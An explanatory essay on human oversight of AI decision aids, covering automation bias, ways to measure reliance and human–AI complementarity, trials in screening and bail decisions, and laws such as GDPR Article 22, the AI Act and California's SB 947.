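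In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Kristina Lång and colleagues ran a trial during actual screening, randomly assigning about 80,000 women either to this procedure or to one in which an AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images. They reported in 2023 that radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.1 in the other group, and did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. The radiologists also saw the AI's risk scores, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of using the scores to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, which is safer than leaving low-risk cases entirely to the AI.

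Agarwal and colleagues went further and suggested that most X-rays be read by either a radiologist or the AI, but not both. The radiologist would then have no AI output to misread, but nobody would catch the mistakes the AI made with high confidence. An institution that does this could also have people read a small random sample of the cases given only to the AI, to find out what mistakes it is missing.

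### Planted errors

People who check a reliable system rarely find errors and may start checking less carefully. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images of cluttered objects for tools, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Airports counter this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught them. A targeting office or a hospital could similarly plant wrong outputs among the system's real ones. Two per shift would give a reviewer errors to find every day, even if real errors were very rare.

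Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped volunteers keep finding rare targets afterwards. They also concluded that rarity mainly changes how readily people report a target and has little effect on how well they can see it. Planting errors in a system's outputs may therefore lead operators to question more correct outputs as well as catch more wrong ones. It can't help operators who lack the evidence to recognise an error.

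The planted cases also have to resemble the system's real mistakes. If a hospital plants only impossible drug doses, its staff may get better at noticing those but not at noticing a plausible dose for the wrong patient. Organizations must also ensure that nobody acts on a planted error, which is simple when an airport adds a picture of a gun to a suitcase scan but harder when a hospital adds a false entry to a patient's record. Airport use shows that the method is practical with professionals, but not how well it would work for diagnoses or welfare decisions.

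### Training with examples of failure

Training can also expose operators to the system's failures before they start work. In a 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to use an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. The larger capsule experiment described earlier supports this finding.

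In both experiments, participants could look up readings that showed whether the aid was right. Doctors often have no such readings, so they might gain more from learning where a system tends to fail than from learning that it can fail. For example, clinicians could study the heat map that marked the bones, learn that the model was responding to age, and then practise on new cases in which it did the same. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test this, but their results suggest that many clinicians would need the practice.

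There is less evidence that general courses help. In the ChatGPT trial, doctors who had taken a 20-hour course still did worse when the advice contained errors, though the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. A hospital that has to train its staff in stages could test whether a course helps by choosing at random who goes first. Before the second group starts, it could give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice and compare how they do.

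## Do operator and system together decide better than either alone?

In the meal experiment on cognitive forcing, people found the right ingredient more often with the AI's help than without it, but less often than the AI did alone.

Complementarity means that operator and system together decide better than either does alone. Showing it requires comparing their joint decisions with those of the unaided person and those of the system alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls beating the unaided person "human augmentation" and beating both "human–AI synergy". The meal experiment shows augmentation without synergy.

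An institution that must leave a decision to a person for legal or ethical reasons mainly needs to know whether the system improves that person's decisions. An institution that is free to automate the decision also needs to know whether adding a person leads to better decisions than using the system alone.

### Why agreement rates mislead

Institutions often track how frequently staff accept a system's outputs, because their records already contain that figure. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. Two operators each accept 92 of its answers and reject 8.

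| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 90 | 85 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 2 | 7 |
| Right outputs rejected | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 8 | 3 |
| Correct decisions | 98 | 88 |

Operators A and B accept the system's outputs at the same rate, but A gets eight more cases right than the system does and B gets two fewer. Counting right and wrong outputs separately shows why. The share of wrong outputs accepted, which measures over-reliance, is 20% for A and 70% for B. The share of right outputs rejected, which measures under-reliance, is zero for A and about 6% for B.

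With yes-or-no questions, rejecting a wrong output always gives the right answer, so

correct decisions = right outputs + wrong outputs rejected − right outputs rejected

An operator therefore makes more correct decisions than the system alone only if more than half of her overrides are right. All of operator A's overrides are right, but only three of operator B's eight are.

These figures still don't show what the system changed, because an operator who accepts an output may have reached the same answer herself. Measuring the change requires knowing her answer before she saw the output. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes two measures, proposed by Schemmer and colleagues, that use this first answer. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which she switched to the system's answer, among those where she was wrong at first and the system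 was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she kept her own answer, among those where she was right at first and the system was wrong.

Suppose A and B would each have been right in 80 cases alone, 72 of the 90 that the system got right and 8 of the 10 that it got wrong. Each then disagrees with the system 26 times, and the system is right in 18 of those disagreements. A switches in all 18 and keeps her own answer in the other 8, so she scores 100% on both measures. B switches in 13 of the 18 (72%) and keeps her answer in 3 of the 8 (38%). With the system's help, B improves from 80 correct decisions to 88, so a hospital that compared her results only with her unaided results would consider the system a success, even though the system alone got 90 right.

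### Relying too much, or on the wrong outputs

Researchers usually define appropriate reliance as accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) that this definition can lead to contradictions. Operator B is an example. She accepted seven wrong outputs and rejected five right ones, so she seems mainly to have over-relied on the system. Yet she would have made two more correct decisions by accepting every output, which suggests that she relied on it too little.

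Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often an operator follows the system from how well she chooses when to follow it. Their "reliance level" is the share of disagreements in which she takes the system's side. It is 18 out of 26, or 69%, for both A and B. They then compare her result with three others:

- The baseline is the better of always following the system and always following one's own first answer. Here it is 90.
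- The benchmark is the result of an ideal decision-maker who picks, in each case, the answer that the evidence favours. If the evidence always showed who was right, it would be 98, because operator and system are both wrong in only two cases.
- The constrained benchmark is the best result possible at the operator's own reliance level. For B it is also 98, since A got 98 at the same level.

The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the loss from relying too much or too little. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the operator's actual result is the loss from failing to tell good outputs from bad. B loses ten decisions, all from failing to tell good outputs from bad. An Operator C who accepted every output would get 90 and lose eight, all from relying too much. To make losses comparable across experiments, Guo and colleagues divide them by the distance between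 baseline and benchmark, which is eight in this example.

C needs to be more willing to override the system. B could get two more decisions right by accepting every output, but to improve further she has to get better at choosing which outputs to reject, which she won't learn from being told to trust AI more or less.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law school test questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment and found that participants had followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this did little to lower their performance. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would barely have improved on it, so no explanation or training could have produced much complementarity.

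The benchmark of 98 may be too high. If nothing on B's screen distinguished right outputs from wrong ones, an ideal decision-maker would also accept every output, and the benchmark would be 90. The main estimates in the reanalysis assume that an ideal decision-maker could have learned the right answer to each case, which may overstate participants' losses. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

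### Radiographers before and after advice

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* is one of the studies that recorded answers before and after advice. Its 94 participants were 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers. Each looked at up to three X-ray examinations from a set of 21 and said whether they showed an injury or disease. The AI was right about only 12 of the 21.

The study gives no clear evidence that participants and the AI together decided better than either alone. Participants seem to have done better with the AI than without it, since their average accuracy rose from 52.2% before they saw any advice to 60.6% at the end. But of the 245 decisions, participants got 149 right and the AI got 153 right. The AI's accuracy was lower, at 57.1%, when each examination is given equal weight, because participants slightly more often saw examinations that the AI got right.

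They rejected 56 of the AI's 153 right diagnoses and accepted 40 of its 92 wrong ones. Just under half of their overrides (52 of 108) were right, so they were slightly less accurate than the AI.

The published accuracy figures aren't enough to calculate Schemmer's measures, because they give only net changes. For example, the rise of 13.4 points when the AI was right could mean that 13% of answers changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way, or that 20% improved and 7% got worse. Some of the improvement may also have come from seeing more images, since the first answers concerned single images and the final ones concerned a whole examination.

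### What happens across many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons in total. The researchers put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

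| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Against the better of the two, deciding tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Against the better of the two, creating tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, AI helped people considerably, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The loss occurred when participants chose among fixed options, as most operators of decision support systems do. Results were significantly better when participants created something, such as a text or an image, but only 34 comparisons involved such tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance.

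The results also depended on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for different tasks. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. One plausible explanation, which the meta-analysis didn't test, is that people who know birds are also better at noticing when the AI has misidentified one.

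Comparing the combination with the better of the two makes the test slightly harder. If a person and a system are equally good, chance will make one of them look better in any given experiment, and the combination has to beat that luckier result. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but far too uncertain to establish a benefit.

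The same researchers have since built an automated version that adds new studies as they appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports its results up to 26 October 2026, from 420 papers on generative AI with 1,955 comparisons. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the comparisons included AI working alone, so most of this research can't show whether the person improved on the AI's performance.

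In the update, dividing the work between person and AI was associated with better results on both tests. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, which the 2024 analysis hadn't found. Both findings are exploratory, because studies that divided the work or offered explanations may have differed in other ways. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. The update leaves out simple predictive models, so it doesn't apply directly to risk scores like Allegheny's.

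Participants in these experiments may have had too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave people 30 cases in one session and never told them the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions with this feedback. Where people received explanations but no feedback, person and system together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). Where people received both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.3), although this estimate is based on 24 comparisons and its interval includes zero.

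None of the studies randomly varied feedback, so something else about them could explain the difference. If feedback does matter, laboratory results may understate how well operators perform when they learn how their cases turned out. Bail judges and child welfare screeners mostly don't learn this, so the less favorable results may be more realistic for them.

### The Public Safety Assessment in Dane County

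The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk score with a real judge and real defendants. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that a clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. The judge received a printout with the Public Safety Assessment's scores and a recommendation only for even-numbered cases. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers.

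The interim data cover 1,891 cases. The judge could demand cash bail or release a defendant on a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return that requires no payment. The judge gave signature bonds to 705 of the 948 defendants in the group with the printout and also to 705 of the 943 in the group without it.

The trial also shows how agreement can mislead. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations in both groups. They matched in about 70% of cases when the judge didn't see the recommendation and about 75% when the judge did. Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, but the decisions didn't become detectably more accurate.

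To measure accuracy, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to deal with selective labels, since nobody knows what defendants given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Randomly assigning which cases come with the score partly solves this problem. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group, and the judge releases 750 from each on signature bonds. Of those released, 200 are rearrested in the group without the score and 190 in the group with it. Because the groups were assigned at random, about the same number in each would be rearrested if everyone got a signature bond. The score has therefore prevented ten mistaken releases. The judge has also released ten more people who stay out of trouble, and so demanded bail needlessly from ten fewer. The total number of mistakes is still unknown, but the score has reduced it by 20.

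In the actual trial, the estimated differences were small and none was statistically significant. The average may hide changes in opposite directions. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the printout made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, but researchers can work out what it would have recommended in every case. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the remaining uncertainty comes from cases that a person refused but the algorithm would have approved, which here means defendants who got cash bail against its recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results the algorithm could have had. Even allowing for this uncertainty, following its recommendations would have imposed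 cash bail needlessly more often than the judge did. Llama 3, a language model given the same inputs as the score, was also harsher than the judge.

Angelova and colleagues found that most bail judges did worse than an algorithm when the two were compared at the same release rate. The Dane County result seems to contradict this, but there the recommendation was cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge demanded it in about 25%. Some of the needless bail may therefore come from the county's strict cut-offs and not from poor predictions.

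Which of the two decides better also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The judge's decisions are better if needlessly demanding bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. If such a release is ten times as bad as a needless demand for bail, these data don't clearly show which decides better. The results cover only about 40% of the trial's cases, so the full data could change them.

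### Sharing the work in breast screening

In the MASAI trial, a Swedish study of breast screening by Kristina Lång and colleagues, one radiologist read each mammogram that the AI gave a risk score of 1 to 9, and two read each one that it scored 10.

The full trial included about 106,000 women. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the group where two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The main result, published in The Lancet in January 2026, was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and so include cancers that screening missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. Chance could explain this difference, but the trial was designed to check that the rate wasn't higher with AI by an important amount, and it wasn't.

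This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment, because it comes from ordinary screening and follows women long enough to find cancers that the radiologists missed. It shows that radiologists with AI can do at least as well as radiologists without it, with much less work. It doesn't show complementarity, since no group had its mammograms read by AI alone.

### Could doctors make a better system worse?

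In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the American medical journal JAMA that doctors' supervision of AI may come to harm patients. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they start from evidence that language models already outperform physicians at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. They then apply the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, that when AI is better than people at a task, adding a person makes the result worse than AI alone. They predict that autonomous AI could be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

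Operator B shows how this could happen without anyone becoming less competent. Suppose the system improves from 90 right answers in 100 to 99, and B still rejects the same proportions of right and wrong outputs. She now rejects about 5.5 right answers and 0.3 wrong ones, so she makes about 94 correct decisions. That is more than before, but she is now five decisions behind the system instead of two. The essay also gives reasons doctors might get worse at supervising, including distrust of algorithms and loss of skill.

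Its evidence that AI is already better has several weaknesses. In one study it cites, GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians who used it, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). But the researchers wrote the prompt for GPT-4's solo attempts, while the physicians wrote their own. Some of the gap may therefore reflect skill at using the model, which training could improve. In another study, the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Most of the evidence comes from written cases, in which someone has already decided which facts matter, or from simulated patients, in which an actor supplies the facts when asked.

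The essay also dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But GPT-4 is an old model too. Still, newer models are considerably more capable, so old studies probably understate what AI can do now. epocrates reports that two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. One runs an AI clinic company, and the other has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

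Even if AI is more accurate on average, some of its rare mistakes may be much worse than a doctor's. Suppose it makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, one of which would kill the patient, and a supervising doctor adds 15 minor errors of her own. If the fatal error is as bad as 100 minor ones, she does more good than harm as long as she has more than a 15% chance of catching it. Patients would then be better off overall, even though accuracy would fall. Supervision therefore helps only if doctors catch such errors often enough, and experiments on automation bias give little reason to assume they do.

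Conditions can also change after a hospital has tested a system. The AI in the radiography study had performed well on its laboratory images but was right about only 57% of the examinations from a real hospital, so letting it work alone because of the laboratory results would have been a serious mistake. But having a doctor approve each output is a poor way to detect such a problem. In the heart-sound trial, few participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. It would probably be better to have doctors diagnose a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers, then compare their diagnoses with the AI's. If they check 200 cases a week and the AI's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, its errors in the sample should rise from about 10 to about 30.

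Another objection is that accuracy is only part of a doctor's job. Vaccaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to the aspects of performance that researchers measured. Someone still has to ask what the patient wants, as with the patients on rivaroxaban. That is a good reason to keep a doctor involved in choosing the treatment, but a weaker reason to let the doctor change the system's risk estimate.

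## When does the law treat the decision as the operator's own?

The law requires some institutions to leave a decision to a person, however accurate their system is. Most of these laws distinguish a decision that a person makes with the help of an output from one that the output effectively determines. A loan officer's signature on a refusal doesn't show which kind of decision it was.

### A credit score as a decision

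Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an exception applies, the person must at least be able to give their side, have a human intervene and contest the decision. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it.

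In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), had to decide how this applies when one company produces a score and another acts on it. The case is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but it called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

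The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include an estimate of how likely someone is to repay a loan, and software had produced that estimate without human involvement. The effect on the applicant was serious because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on such a score, the GDPR prohibits the agency from producing it unless an exception applies.

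The court worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, the agency would not have owed OQ an explanation, and the bank couldn't have given her one because it didn't know how the agency calculated the score.

The legal status of a score therefore depends on what its recipients do with it. An agency could sell identical scores to two banks and fall under Article 22 because of how only one of them uses the scores. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about lenders. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case, and whether an exception applied.

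The judgment sets no threshold for how often a lender has to follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. A high refusal rate can't show that the bank drew strongly on the score, because its staff might have refused many of the same applicants on their income and debts alone. A court would need to know how staff handled similar applicants without the score.

### A risk score at sentencing

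Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a defendant from 1 to 10 on three kinds of risk. He was rated high-risk on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

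In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that the score used at his sentencing had violated his constitutional right to due process. He objected that he couldn't test its accuracy because the company that produced it kept its method secret, that it was based on the behaviour of a group, and that it took his gender into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. It noted that Loomis had seen the same assessment as the sentencing judge and could dispute it, that a judge could weigh it against everything else known about him, and that including gender made the predictions more accurate.

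They also set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. It may help the judge decide whether the community can safely supervise an offender, but it may not be the determining factor. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score has to warn that:

- the company has not disclosed how it weighs the factors;
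- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies question whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- it was meant for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These limits are hard to apply separately. A judge who thinks an offender is too dangerous to supervise in the community will usually send him to prison, so a score that influences the judge's view of the danger also influences the decision to imprison.

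In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" the score but not "rely" on it, in the sense of depending on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson added that judges who consider such a tool must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

But a judge's account of his own reasoning is weak evidence of how the score affected his decision. The sentencing judge said afterwards that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that he had given it "little or no weight". He may have been right, but he couldn't observe what he would have done without it. Participants in Green and Chen's bail experiment didn't seem to notice that a score had changed their decisions. A judge can also meet the requirement to give independent reasons by listing facts that would have seemed less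 serious to him if the score had been low.

The two courts looked for different evidence. The CJEU relied on a finding about how banks usually respond to low scores. Such a finding can reveal an influence that no individual loan officer would admit to, but it can't show what decided a particular application. The Wisconsin court examined one judge's explanation for a defendant's sentence. This approach gives a defendant something specific to appeal against, but it would miss a judge who follows the score in nearly every case and always gives another reason.

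### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The GDPR covers decisions that use personal data. The EU's AI Act also regulates the design of AI systems, with its strictest requirements for "high-risk" ones, which include many systems for hiring, credit, policing and migration. Under Article 14, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

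1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
2. remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls "automation bias";
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone may act on it. If each of them wrongly accepts 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 9%. In practice they will look at the same blurred photograph, so they will probably make many of the same mistakes. EU or national lawmakers who consider this check disproportionate can waive it for police, border and asylum authorities.

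Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use and inform the provider if the system may pose a serious risk. The deployer generally has to tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

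This division of duties gives the provider and the deployer each some control over automation bias. The provider designs the screen, while the deployer decides how many cases each person reviews and what happens to staff who disagree with an output. A provider can warn about over-reliance in its instructions, but it can't give a caseworker more time. The wording about bias is also modest, since an operator can be aware of a tendency to over-rely and still over-rely on outputs. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that people have to catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that defining when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer has recognised automation bias, remains a challenge.

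Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July, had postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

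### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about which cases count as meaningful involvement.

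A Cigna doctor who signed off on a case in 1.2 seconds would presumably fail this test. It's less clear how a court would treat an official who spends ten minutes on each file and always agrees with the output.

Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations may now take most significant decisions by machine if they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions now apply mainly to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that, for all other data, the change would remove people's right to meaningful human involvement in significant decisions about them.

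The Act has a looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human a chance to accept, reject or influence them. If an official could have intervened but never did, the decision wouldn't count as entirely automated, even though the official may not have been meaningfully involved.

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains that human review has two roles in British law. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and data protection law can also require an organisation to provide it. The first role gives agencies an incentive to add a reviewer, because the Act's safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply if a caseworker reviews each output and her involvement counts as meaningful. An applicant whose caseworker agrees with nearly every output could then lose the Act's right to contest the decision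 and get little independent judgement in return. Other laws may still entitle the applicant to a review, and LOTI says that any review must be more than a token gesture.

### California's law on dismissals

California has a more specific rule for employers, SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which applies from 1 July 2027. He vetoed an earlier version in October 2025 because he thought it was overly broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). The bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents it as the first American law of its kind in his office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026).

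According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on an output, a person must corroborate the decision, and if that person can't do so or finds the output misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on such a system, and describe the worker's data on request. In a legal case, once someone shows that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps workers, who seldom have access to evidence of how a manager reached a decision.

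The law also lists what a reviewer can use for corroboration, such as personnel files, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses, but it allows the data behind the output too. Suppose a faulty warehouse scanner records a worker as idle for two hours a day, and the system recommends firing him. A reviewer who checks only the scanner's log will see the same two hours and confirm the recommendation. Talking to the worker's supervisor might reveal the fault, but the law doesn't require the reviewer to do so.

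### Green's and Elish's objections

All these rules assume that a person can make a system's decisions safer or fairer. Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiment with Yiling Chen, disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies. He argued that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems without fixing them.

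For example, a legislature might reject an algorithm that wrongly refuses benefits to 100 of every 1,000 applicants, but approve it once officials promise that a caseworker will review each refusal. If caseworkers catch 10 of the 100 errors, 90 people are still wrongly refused by a system that the legislature approved because of the promised review.

The first half of Green's argument is too strong if it means that operators never provide a useful check. Allegheny's screeners seem to have compensated for some wrong scores, while most of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied made things worse. But this variation supports his main recommendation, which is that an agency should justify using an algorithm at all, and present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to approve the system.

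In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, even if that person had little control over what happened. In her analogy, the person protects the system and the organisations behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which the operators took much of the blame. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led them to think it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the output, but the designers had chosen a light that made this mistake easy.

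Cases like this show that blame can be misplaced, but not how often it is. Operators sometimes deserve blame, for instance when they had the time, evidence and authority to correct an error but didn't try. Oversight rules make misplaced blame more likely when they hold a person responsible without giving her that time, evidence and authority. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, calls such oversight "procedural theater". The SCHUFA judgment reduces this risk by placing duties on the company that produces the score, even though someone at the bank makes the final decision.

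### The case for human review

One reply to Green is that review also protects a person's right to be heard. If OQ could show a loan officer that an entry about her was wrong, the officer would need to look at the evidence and have the authority to act on it, but wouldn't need to predict defaults better than SCHUFA's model. Even when the decision stays the same, the applicant has had a chance to respond to the reasons for it, which many people regard as part of fair treatment.

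This argument supports hearings for people who object to a decision more than it supports having someone approve every output in advance. An applicant who objects often brings facts that the system lacked, whereas a routine reviewer may have only the system's inputs. But hearings help only the people who ask for them, and the plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit allege that hardly any patients appealed. A right to contest decisions therefore can't make up for a system that is often wrong.

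The other reply is that a law can require evidence that oversight works, as Green himself recommends. Spatola wants agencies to test whether their staff can still detect a system's failures after using it for some time. An agency could do this by planting errors among the system's outputs while staff handle their normal workload, without telling them which cases are tests.

A regulator would also have to count the correct outputs that reviewers reverse, and decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Catching wrongful refusals of benefits could justify causing some small overpayments. If the reviewers failed the test, the agency would have to improve the review or justify the system as if it made the decisions alone.
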